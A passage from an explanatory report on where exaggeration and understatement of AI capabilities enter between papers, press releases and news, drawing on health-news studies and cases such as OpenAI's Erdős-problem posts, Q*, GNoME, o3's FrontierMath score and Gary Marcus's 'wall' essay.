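Leach shows more convincingly that industry and senators shared these ideas than that senators got them from industry. As an example of inevitability, Leach quotes William Dally of the chip company Nvidia, who said that the genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Leach also quotes a chief executive on the Chinese approach, but Senator Chris Coons had worried about Chinese values in AI four hearings earlier. The senators may have picked up these ideas earlier from lobbyists, newspapers or each other, but the transcripts don't show whether they did.

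The share of industry witnesses also depends on how they are coded. Leach says ten of the sixteen participants were industry representatives, although the paper's list has 21 names. On that list, eight witnesses (38%) have only a technology-industry label. Adding academics with industry ties and former employees raises the number to thirteen (62%). Some of those former employees came to criticise the companies, so counting them as industry voices would be misleading.

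Leach also relies on a capability claim that the hearings did not test. Leach writes in the background section that "rather than learning or understanding, AI models copy", and in the conclusion endorses the view that the technology will never live up to its promises. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of open mathematical problems, which contradicts the first statement because nobody had a proof to copy. A reader who starts from that premise will class many optimistic statements as misunderstandings without checking each one. Some of them were probably exaggerated, but the study gives no way to tell which.

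### Why tone is not accuracy

A negative story can claim that AI is very capable ("AI agents broke into another company's servers") or that it is weak ("the chatbot cannot do simple arithmetic"). Coders who sort stories into costs and benefits count both as costs. In the sample of Vicsek and colleagues, the most common cost, present in 53% of articles, was that AI falls short technically. A few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, which was also coded as a cost. A newspaper could therefore look cautious because it underclaims, warns of dangerous abilities, or does a little of each. In alignment-relevant news, underclaiming and warning of dangerous abilities are opposite errors, if they are errors at all.

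The coding also discards most hedges. Vicsek and colleagues' coders recorded a benefit the same way whether the article called it possible or certain, treating it differently only if the article called it unlikely. "This drug-discovery system may save lives" and "this drug-discovery system will save lives" would therefore get the same code, although calibration is about the difference between them.

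Cautious coverage in 2021 and 2022 was not necessarily well calibrated either. Some of the articles predicted small, gradual steps, and the few that mentioned superintelligence or artificial general intelligence tended to criticise the ideas as unrealistic. ChatGPT came out five months after the sample ends. Judging whether those articles understated what AI could do would require comparing what each one said AI could not do with the systems available the week it was published.

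No content analysis of AI news from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. Part of the field has moved away from the question. Dodds and colleagues, who edited a special journal issue on the subject, propose in *AI hype in journalism* that researchers ask how hype works instead of whether it is justified. That approach can show, for example, that reporters on automation quoted government officials until the subject became "AI" and then turned to technology executives, but it cannot show which of the executives were right.

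*Frontier Lag* (2026), the closest thing to an accuracy check, audited 12,668 academic papers that tested AI systems. It compared each system with the best one at the time, using an index of general ability. The median paper's system was 10.45 points behind, and this lag is growing by about 4 points a year. For scale, 10.45 points is 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. Even so, 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. The odds of such a conclusion rose 23% a year, enough to raise a 50% share to about 55% in one year.

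A reporter who reads only the abstract may thus write "AI fails at diagnosis" about a system that is well out of date. Abstracts also rarely state whether a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, was on. Among papers that tested models with this mode, only 2.2% reported the setting in the abstract, and 21.2% reported it anywhere in the paper. The doubtful conclusions are mainly those drawn from failures, since successes usually carry over to newer models, as Bowman noted. The audit therefore does not show that half the abstracts are wrong.

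For news, a researcher would need to collect each story and the evidence behind it. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* does this for another field. It codes scientific papers and the press releases and news articles about them, and finds by far the fewest speculations and promises in the papers. Health news researchers have used similarly linked documents to find the step at which exaggeration enters.

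## Where exaggeration enters between paper, press release and news story

Many scientific findings reach the public through three documents: the paper, a press release that a university or journal sends to reporters, and the news story. Researchers can see where a claim became stronger by coding it in all three with the same rules. A group at Cardiff University has done this in a series of studies of British health news, which covered diets and drugs, not AI.

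### Coding one claim three times

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. For findings based on correlations, coders rated how strongly each main claim implied cause and effect. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom of the scale, "might increase" and "can increase" are higher, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is at the top. If the release is worded more strongly than the paper, the exaggeration entered at the university. If the release matches the paper and the story is stronger, a reporter or editor probably added the exaggeration.

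The coders used similar scales for advice to readers and for claims about people based on studies of animals, cells or simulations. Each set of documents took three to four hours to code.

Exaggeration is measured against the paper's wording, so a release that faithfully copies an exaggerated paper counts as accurate. This happens often. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, estimated that 40% of 168 papers based on correlations already contained causal claims. Conversely, a fair summary of an over-cautious paper's findings looks exaggerated.

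### How closely the news follows the release

About a third or more of the university releases went beyond the papers they described, and news stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the release did. The Cardiff group then repeated the analysis on 534 releases from leading journals, including the Lancet, Nature and Science, in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016). They analysed a new sample of releases from the universities in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019). The table gives all three sets of results. The journal study had too few news stories about animal research to analyse.

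| Releases | Type of claim | Releases that went beyond the paper | News exaggerated when the release was | News exaggerated when the release was not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| | Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| | Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 |
| | Cause from correlation | 21% | 80% | 26% | 10.9 |
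| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| | Cause from correlation | 27% | 82% | 16% | 23.7 |
| | Animals to humans | 21% | 72% | 9% | 26.5 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the top row, the odds of exaggerated advice in the news were 0.58 ÷ 0.42 = 1.38 after an exaggerated release and 0.17 ÷ 0.83 = 0.205 after any other. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 6.7, while the published figure is 6.5. Rounding is enough to explain the difference, because percentages that round to 58 and 17 allow odds ratios from 6.4 to 7.1.

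An odds ratio is easy to misreport. Here, an odds ratio of 56 corresponds to exaggeration being about nine times as common after an exaggerated release (86% against 9.6%), not 56 times. For advice, the odds ratio of 6.5 corresponds to a rate 3.4 times as high.

When the press release had not exaggerated, 17% of news stories still exaggerated advice and 18% exaggerated causal claims. But judging by the number of stories per release in the 2014 study, about three-quarters of the stories with exaggerated advice, and about seven in ten of those with exaggerated causal claims, followed a release that had exaggerated.

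The link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in news no longer appeared in the 2014–15 sample. Bratton and colleagues found slightly more exaggerated advice in the news when the release contained none, though the difference was not significant. Advice is hard to code because papers and newspapers address different audiences. A paper may tell doctors what to prescribe, and a newspaper can reasonably turn that into a suggestion that readers ask their doctor. The links for causal claims and animal research remained.

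None of this proves that releases cause exaggerated news. Some findings may be easy to exaggerate, so that a press officer and a reporter make the same mistake independently. Sumner and colleagues consider this less likely, because the quotations and facts in the stories also seem to come from the release.

### Whether caution costs coverage

Press officers might exaggerate because they expect bolder releases to get more coverage. In the 2014 study, 59% of releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one news story, against 52% of the others. The gaps for causal claims and animal research were also about seven points. None was statistically significant, and the Cardiff group concluded that there was no evidence that exaggeration increases coverage. The study doesn't rule out an increase, though, because the data for advice were compatible with anything from a six-point decrease to a 21-point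 increase. Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 129 university releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to be picked up.

The evidence on caveats is more reassuring for cautious press officers. The Cardiff group's 2016 study combined the university and journal samples, for a total of 996 releases and 1,250 news stories. Only about one release in seven contained a caveat. Of releases with a caveat about cause, 63% led to news, compared with 47% of those without. For caveats about advice, the figures were 48% and 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Caveats about cause appeared in 46% of news stories when the release had one and 10% when it did not. Those percentages give an odds ratio of about 7.6, which matches the results section, but the abstract reports 9.5.

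Caveats in press releases may have reached news stories partly because they were rare. Sumner and colleagues warn that reporters might start to ignore them if every release had one.

Press releases may also have improved. Overstated causal claims fell from 28% of releases in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015, just after the widely discussed first study came out. Bratton and colleagues do not claim credit for the drop. The comparison covers only 98 releases, and the rate in 2011 was 19%, so the 2014 rate may just have been unusually high. The sample also overlaps heavily with that of the 2019 replication, so the two papers are not independent.

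The share of news stories that were overstated fell less, from 30% to 20%, and the drop was not statistically significant. A drop of about that size is expected if 70% of overstated releases and 15% of the others lead to overstated stories. Cutting the share of overstated releases from 28% to 13% would then lower the share of overstated stories from about 30% to 22%. Halving exaggeration in press releases would therefore remove only about a quarter of it from the news.

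### The randomised trial

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on whether the wording of a press release changes the news. Nine British press offices sent in their health releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 of these to four groups. For one group, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, for example by changing "increases" to "may increase" if the study was only observational. For another, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got an irrelevant change of synonym. Press offices could refuse the suggestions. Coders who didn't know which group a release belonged to then examined 2,257 news stories.

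Adams and colleagues analysed the results in two ways. An *intention-to-treat* analysis compares the randomly assigned groups, whether or not the press office accepted the suggestion. An *as-treated* analysis compares releases by their published wording, regardless of assignment.

| Outcome | Intention-to-treat: suggestion made / not made | As-treated: wording present / absent |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matches the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
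| Main claim in the story matches the evidence | 62% / 60% (not significant) | 67% / 39% |
| Story comments on cause and effect | 15% / 10% (not significant) | 20% / under 1% |
| Release gets any coverage, by matched claims | 55% / 55% | 58% and 60% (not significant) |
| Release gets any coverage, by comment on cause | 53% / 56% (not significant) | 66% / 52% |

The as-treated differences are large, but randomisation doesn't protect them from confounding. A press office that writes carefully may also work with careful scientists and reporters, or choose subjects that are harder to sensationalise. Only the intention-to-treat results can show cause and effect by themselves, and those effects are small.

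The differences in the randomised comparison are small largely because the groups' releases ended up so similar. Many draft releases were already cautious, and press offices accepted only 41% of the suggested headline changes and 60% of those to main claims. Among releases about observational studies, 91% had a cautious main claim where the researchers had intervened and 82% where they had not. If the 28-point as-treated difference for main claims were entirely causal, that nine-point difference between the groups' releases would move the news by about 2.5 points, and the observed change was two. The same calculation for comments on cause gives four or five points, and the observed change was five. The randomised results are therefore about what a real effect of the as-treated size would produce, but they are also compatible with no effect.

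The significant result for headlines is less solid than it looks because it came almost entirely from the releases that got both suggestions. For those releases, 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group and 49% where the researchers had suggested only matching the claims to the evidence.

The trial gives better evidence that cautious press releases lose little news coverage than that they make news stories more cautious. But the margin of error for coverage allows a fall from 55% to about 46%, which a press officer would notice.

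### The Berkeley release on AI and persistence

On 9 October 2026 the University of California, Berkeley, published a press release with the headline "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". Cutts reported that two days later the biologist Carl Bergstrom criticised it on social media as far more dramatic than the study. Rachit Dubey, one of the paper's authors, replied that the press was misrepresenting the work and that the team had never advocated such language. Bergstrom answered that scientists can correct their university's releases and are at fault if they don't.

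Liu, Christian and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) first appeared in April. In its three experiments, 1,222 people in the United States answered fraction or reading questions online. Some had a chatbot that could give them the correct answers, but it disappeared without warning before the last three questions. Nobody lost money for wrong answers or skipping.

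The press office's headline was about the less certain of the study's two findings, that people gave up more often after losing the chatbot. The stronger finding was that they solved fewer problems than people who had never had it, in all three experiments (57% against 73%, 71% against 77%, and 76% against 89%). In the first experiment, chatbot users also skipped more of the final problems (20% against 11%), but the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants could pass that test with the chatbot's help. When the researchers fixed this in a larger second experiment, the difference shrank to 10% against 7% and was not significant. It was significant in the reading experiment (8% against 1%), which had 168 people in the final analysis.

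Under the Cardiff rules, however, the headline might not count as an exaggerated causal claim, because the researchers ran randomised experiments and could legitimately write about causes. The paper's title has no hedge, its abstract mentions effects after about ten minutes, and the April text includes the statement that AI assistance "erodes precisely these capacities". But the headline left out the study's limits, and "erodes your ability" suggests lasting damage to a general skill. Liu and colleagues urged caution about extending the results to all tasks, and they tested people immediately, so they could not tell whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

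Dubey's complaint is only partly fair. The team had itself used the verb, and in an earlier Engadget story, *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains*, Dubey had warned of a "generation of learners" who would not know what they were capable of. But Dubey works at the University of California, Los Angeles. The Berkeley author was Brian Christian, and researchers at other universities may never have seen the release before it went out. Bergstrom's rule works best when only one press office handles a paper.

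News stories added exaggerations of their own, some before the release existed. In May, Cramer's *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (2026) turned lower scores on a few questions into a claim about the brain, which nobody had measured. On 14 October, 张梦然's *用10分钟AI，人类专注力就打折* (2026) kept the word "may" in its text but dropped it from the headline, roughly "Use AI for 10 minutes and human concentration is marked down". The Chinese story also described the second experiment as if people without AI had persevered to the end while former AI users got things wrong or gave up, though former users solved 71% of the problems. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation* (2026) appeared on 26 October, more than two weeks after Bergstrom's criticism. Its opening sentence summarises the finding accurately, limiting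 it to "similar tasks" after the help is gone, but the headline still includes the ten minutes and the word "erode".

### When the company is the source

A laboratory's announcement about its own product differs from a university release in several ways that matter for these findings.

The Cardiff method needs a baseline written for other experts, usually before the publicity began, but claims about AI are often made without a paper. For a theorem, the written proof and the Lean file can serve instead. When a company claims that an unreleased model can run a research project for a week, outsiders may have only the announcement. A coder could then check whether journalists exaggerated the announcement, but not whether the company exaggerated its results.

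If an executive makes a bold claim on a call with reporters and the written announcement is milder, a researcher who compares only documents will wrongly attribute the bolder claim to the reporters. Recordings or transcripts of press calls would prevent this mistake.

AI companies also have different reasons to exaggerate than universities do. The Cardiff group found that caveats in universities' press releases didn't appear to reduce news coverage. A leading AI company gets coverage almost regardless of its wording, so caveats should affect its coverage even less. But it is also addressing customers, investors and future employees, and the health studies did not measure how caution affects them. Competition may matter as well. Journals exaggerated less than universities, and Sumner and colleagues suggest that weaker competition between journals may be one reason. If so, we would expect AI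 companies racing one another to exaggerate more, though the health studies did not test this.

Copying is the habit most likely to carry over from health news to AI news. Reporters with a few hours to write will borrow the announcement's wording, whether or not it is cautious. Adams and colleagues think reporters respond to how confident a claim sounds rather than to the study's design. That would make the finding apply beyond health, but they add that this remains to be confirmed. Their figures also suggest that a company should put its caution in the main claim. In coverage of observational studies, 64% of news stories had a cautious main claim when the press release did, but only 20% repeated a separate caveat from the release. A sentence about how much human help an AI system received will probably not reach most readers if it is in the eighth paragraph of a blog post, and putting "with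 human guidance" in the headline has a better chance of reaching them.

The language of AI papers is getting stronger. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counts sensational words, such as those stressing novelty or importance, in abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Their rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, far faster than in preprints outside machine learning. AI results became more important in those years, so some of the stronger words may be deserved. But anyone who judges press releases and news stories against these papers will probably miss more exaggeration each year.

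Another limit of the Cardiff coding for alignment-relevant news is that it records only claims that became stronger. Suppose a company's technical report states that an agent broke into a test network in three of ten attempts. Coders would catch "AI can break into any company" as an overclaim. But under the health rules they would count "AI struggles to break into test network" as no exaggeration, even though it leaves out that the agent sometimes succeeded. A study of AI news would have to score changes in both directions and separately record the success rate, the amount of human help and the conditions of the test.

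The work would be slow by hand, since the journal data alone took the Cardiff group about 700 full days to code. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes software that looks for exaggeration by comparing the strength of claims in a health paper and its press release. It notes that earlier attempts had trained on unrelated papers and releases because no standard collection of matched pairs existed. To use this approach on AI companies, somebody would first have to assemble the matched documents, including those the companies now keep private.

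## Cases in which capability claims went too far

Most evidence on how AI companies' claims grow comes from detailed accounts of single episodes. The best documented episode lasted about a week in October 2025, when OpenAI staff described the same piece of work in several posts on X. One post presented a literature search as ten mathematical discoveries.

### GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started the online catalogue of Erdős problems in 2023 for personal use. It marks each problem "open" or "solved", and at the end of October 2025 it listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. A problem marked open may already have been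 solved, because Erdős's problems and their solutions are scattered over decades of journals.

Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, told Scientific American that he entered one problem, number 339, into ChatGPT and got back a reference to its solution. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that the model had "solved" the problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave to work at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search for a solution to every problem marked open. According to the timeline in eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made "significant partial progress" on eleven others.

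Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, passed on Sellke's post as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and added that the problems had all been open for decades. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* reports Weil's later explanation that he had misunderstood the post.

Evidence already public suggested that GPT-5 had not solved the ten Erdős problems itself. Days earlier, Bubeck had explained what it did with problem 339, one of the ten, and the posts included no new proofs because GPT-5 had not written any. Bubeck still used the phrase "found solutions" in a later post. The Decoder criticised the wording, saying Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had really contributed. Marcus, a critic, puts the post's views at 100,000 in *Erdosgate*, his account of the affair.

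Everybody at OpenAI who spread the claim had a stake in it. So did two of the critics reporters quoted, Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival Google DeepMind and called the post "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who joked about it. Bloom supplied the evidence against it: "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of." Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) ends with Bloom's praise for the literature search as impressive enough without the embellishment.

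Weil deleted the post over the weekend. The news outlets mostly wrote about it afterwards, so their headlines were about the embarrassment. People who learned of it from Sherwood News or Fortune, where Nusca's headline ended with a doubtful "Well…", got the claim and the correction together, but those who saw only the posts on X may never have seen the correction.

The table compares four wordings on four of the five questions to ask of a claim. Nobody was wrong on the remaining question, whether the solutions were correct, because mathematicians had published them long before.

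| Wording | Was the result new? | Who did the mathematics? | How hard were the problems? | What ability does it suggest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck, 12 October: "solved" by realising that someone already had | Right | Right | Not addressed | Literature search, which is right |
| Sellke: ten problems "listed as open" | True of the website, but misleading to anyone who doesn't know what the label means | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
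| Weil: "previously unsolved", open for decades | Wrong | Wrong, since GPT-5 gets the credit for other people's proofs | Wrong for at least one problem, which had stood for about three years | Proving new theorems, which is wrong |
| A Bloomberg columnist: GPT-5 "regurgitated" answers "as its own" | Right | Half right, since GPT-5 had named the papers | Not addressed | Copying, which is too weak |

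Erdős and two colleagues published problem number 1043 in 1958. The mathematician Christian Pommerenke settled it in 1961 in a side remark between two theorems, but later readers overlooked the remark.

Most of the damage came from Weil's omission of the words "listed as." A website can list a problem as open even after someone has solved it, so "listed as open" does not mean "unsolved." No new information came in between the two posts. The phrase "found solutions" made the slip easier because it can mean either finding existing solutions in a library or working out new ones.

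### Corrections that went too far

Some of the people who corrected Weil went too far themselves. The Bloomberg column in the table is Olson's *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025). Landymore wrote in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* that all ChatGPT seemed to have done was copy someone else's homework. But Sawhney and Sellke had told the model to look for published solutions, and they saw no case in which it falsely claimed to have found a correct reference. The claim that the answers were GPT-5's own came from people at OpenAI.

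The search also required more than matching words. For problem 750, the paper GPT-5 found proves a slightly different result, and GPT-5 identified the easy step that connects that result to the problem. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem and uses different vocabulary.

Olson's description does fit another episode in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes, and after several false starts it produced an elegant proof. They were excited until they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, though a fresh query later turned up the paper.

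Olson also treated the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier", which doesn't follow. The exercise tested whether GPT-5 could find old proofs, and the model did well. The exercise was poor evidence on whether GPT-5 could write new proofs, because nobody had asked it to. Weil's post was evidence about how carefully OpenAI's executives check what they announce.

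The Decoder misquoted Bloom, printing "a dramatic misinterpretation" instead of "misrepresentation". The change made the criticism milder because it shifted the fault towards whoever read the result.

### From false to true in seven months

Sawhney and Sellke's paper appeared on 20 November 2025 and contained one new solution, to problem 848. GPT-5 supplied an idea, and the two mathematicians combined it with earlier suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site. Weil could then have accurately posted that GPT-5 had helped people solve one problem.

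Others repeated Weil's mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts how two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, had GPT-5.2 write a proof for problem 333. On Christmas morning Barreto posted it as, to the best of their knowledge, the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error at once, said it was the second time, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that problem 397, one of several that GPT-5.2 Pro proved the following January, had appeared in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Barreto and Price also trusted the label "open", though they had no company to promote, so commercial interest can't fully explain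 this kind of error.

Barreto and Price's proof of problem 728, from early January 2026, was still considered new after the literature search. Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems marked open, listing four new solutions separately from nine existing solutions that had been overlooked. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of 353 open problems at a few hundred dollars each.

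On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number could grow only barely faster than *n*, at a rate of at most *n* to the power 1 + *o*(1), where *o*(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The model constructed arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + *δ* such pairs, for a fixed *δ* above zero, and Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. OpenAI released the proof together with a paper by nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, who had checked it.

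*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) includes an individual assessment from each author. Bloom wrote that one can "unambiguously say that the AI has solved a $500 Erdős problem", referring to the prize Erdős had offered, but added that the result was a counterexample built by extending Erdős's own construction, and that it gave geometers no new tools of the kind a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

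Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, first heard of the result from Bubeck on a video call and came away thinking that the model had *proved* the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon have nothing left to do, and was relieved the next morning when an email made clear that it was a disproof. A proof seemed to require a major new idea, whereas a computer could conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things. Gowers is a Fields medallist and had spoken directly to a well-informed member of the company's staff, yet he believed a stronger claim than the true one. A reporter who called him that evening could have published the overclaim on the word of an eminent and sincere source.

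By the end of May 2026 the two DeepMind teams alone had reported thirteen new solutions, so by then Weil's sentence would have been true if it had said "AI" instead of "GPT-5". It was an overclaim when Weil wrote it, and Bloom was right to correct it. But anyone who cites the affair today to show that AI cannot do original mathematics is underclaiming.

### Q*, a rumour with no document

On 22 November 2023, the day after Sam Altman regained his job as OpenAI's chief executive, Reuters reported that several of the company's researchers had written to its board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The discovery concerned a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Reuters linked the letter to the board's decision to dismiss Altman days earlier.

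The public had no evidence to examine. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the story's only detail about the system's ability was that it could solve some mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. The story relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who were relaying what the researchers thought, so readers got the claim third-hand. Readers also couldn't tell what the two people stood to gain, in a week when OpenAI's staff and board had been fighting openly over who would run the company. The headline, "OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster, sources say", kept the attribution but described school-level mathematics as a breakthrough.

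The linguist Emily Bender dismissed the story about Q* by pointing to OpenAI's record, which could not show whether Q* worked. In a thread of posts, she recalled that the company's chief scientist had suggested ChatGPT might be slightly conscious.

In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released the result as o1, a model with a reasoning mode. OpenAI reported that the new kind of model scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for its predecessor. Leading laboratories now build models with reasoning modes. The technical rumour was therefore well founded, but no public evidence in 2023 supported the claim that the discovery threatened humanity.

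The link to Altman's dismissal looks weaker. The Verge soon quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter, and in March 2024 OpenAI said an outside law firm's review had found that concerns about safety or the pace of development did not lead to the dismissal. OpenAI is an interested source here too. Reuters never issued a clear correction, and it is hard to see what it would have corrected, since the two people may well have told its reporters exactly what it printed.

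### GNoME and the meaning of "material"

A week after the Q* story, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, which it called equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. The headline was "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning." The public evidence was good. *Nature* published the paper the same day, and DeepMind released data on the roughly 380,000 structures it predicted were most stable. The paper reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures. The evidence for the rest was computational. The company's researchers, who had an obvious stake, framed the story.

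In April 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri published a review of a sample of the 380,000 compounds. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They also objected to the word "material". Chemists call a compound a material only when it does something useful, so in their view DeepMind had published a list of proposed compounds and no new materials. They did think the method was promising. As with "found solutions", outsiders took a word that specialists use narrowly to mean something grander.

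Cheetham and Seshadri's critique of GNoME appeared in a specialist journal more than four months after the announcement. Open Forum's *AI 'nothingburgers'* (2026), a column about overhyped AI, later overstated the critique. It says that experts examined the study and dismissed its results as "hallucinations" that were also very similar to known materials. "Hallucination" usually refers to a chatbot's inventions, but GNoME's structures came with calculations of their stability, although a stable crystal can still be useless. "Similar to known materials" is closer to what Cheetham and Seshadri wrote, but they had examined only a sample and had not dismissed the whole list.

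### o3 and the missing test conditions

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with private answers. Other models scored 2% or less. OpenAI's Mark Chen said in the broadcast that o3 had passed 25% at aggressive computing settings, meaning that the model could use far more computing power on each problem than an ordinary user would get. Outsiders could see only a chart, which also showed a much lower score at a more modest setting.

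OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, although the test might have looked independent because the research group Epoch AI had built it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's funding and access only after the announcement. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open about this.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it within days and measured about 10% on a benchmark where OpenAI had presented a higher score. Epoch's possible reasons for the gap included more computing power in OpenAI's test, a different set-up around the model and a different selection of problems. Another testing group, the ARC Prize Foundation, confirmed that the released o3 was not the model it had tested in December. TechCrunch's headline was "OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied".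 The word "implied" was accurate, because OpenAI's original chart had also shown the lower figure.

This was the mildest of the four overclaims. The 25.2% was probably accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but the mistake was letting people think they would be able to use it. The correction took four months because nobody outside OpenAI could run o3 before then. Other models passed 25% in Epoch AI's own tests before the end of 2025.

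### Why these cases give no error rate

Cases like these can show at which step a claim became exaggerated, but not how often this happens. Journalists and critics write about the embarrassing cases and rarely about announcements that turned out to be accurate. Four errors among forty announcements would be an error rate of 10 percent, while four among four thousand would be 0.1 percent.

In DeepMind's January study of the Erdős problems, nine of thirteen successes were rediscoveries. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 of the problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly through literature search. A reporter who heard in early 2026 that AI had "solved" an Erdős problem should therefore have thought it more likely than not that someone had solved it before. But this evidence covers only one list over a few months, and it doesn't show how often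 people wrongly announced old solutions as new.

Broad counts of the open problems AI has solved are hard to find. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects papers in which people used AI on open problems, but warns that the collection shows the kinds of claims people make, not how many open problems AI has definitely solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an attempt to turn the Erdős problems, 652 of which were still unsolved, into a more rigorous test. A fixed list of problems would at least let outsiders count failures as well as successes.

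Claims that outsiders could check are also overrepresented among these cases. Bloom could refute Weil because the ten problems had public web pages and the solutions were in libraries. Outsiders could not check the claims about Q*, and if the project had come to nothing, the public might never have found out.

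## Cases in which capabilities were understated

Identifying when a claim became wrong is harder for underclaims than for overclaims. Kevin Weil's post about ten Erdős problems was wrong on the day he published it, but a claim like "AI has hit a wall" may be defensible when it is made and out of date a month later. A careful statement can also become an underclaim when an editor or a reader gives it a broader meaning.

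### Gary Marcus and the wall

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, is the method behind almost all current AI. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) is an essay by Gary Marcus, the critic who later wrote about OpenAI's Erdős posts. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, had argued for most of his career that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules as ordinary software does. He therefore had a professional stake in whether deep learning was hitting a wall.

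The headline presented the wall as a fact, but in the text Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" (scaling means making models and their training data larger). He had evidence for this. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had built models larger than OpenAI's GPT-3 and found that size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. When GPT-3 was given a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank it and died.

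In the essay, Marcus also corrected an overclaim. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus pointed out that six years later, AI had not replaced a single radiologist.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a year after the essay, reasoned far better than GPT-3. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay had been about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. That describes much of the essay fairly but leaves out its suggestion that the limits might already have arrived, which GPT-4 contradicted. The claim about AGI is harder to test, because people disagree about what would count as AGI and companies have since added other methods to scaling.

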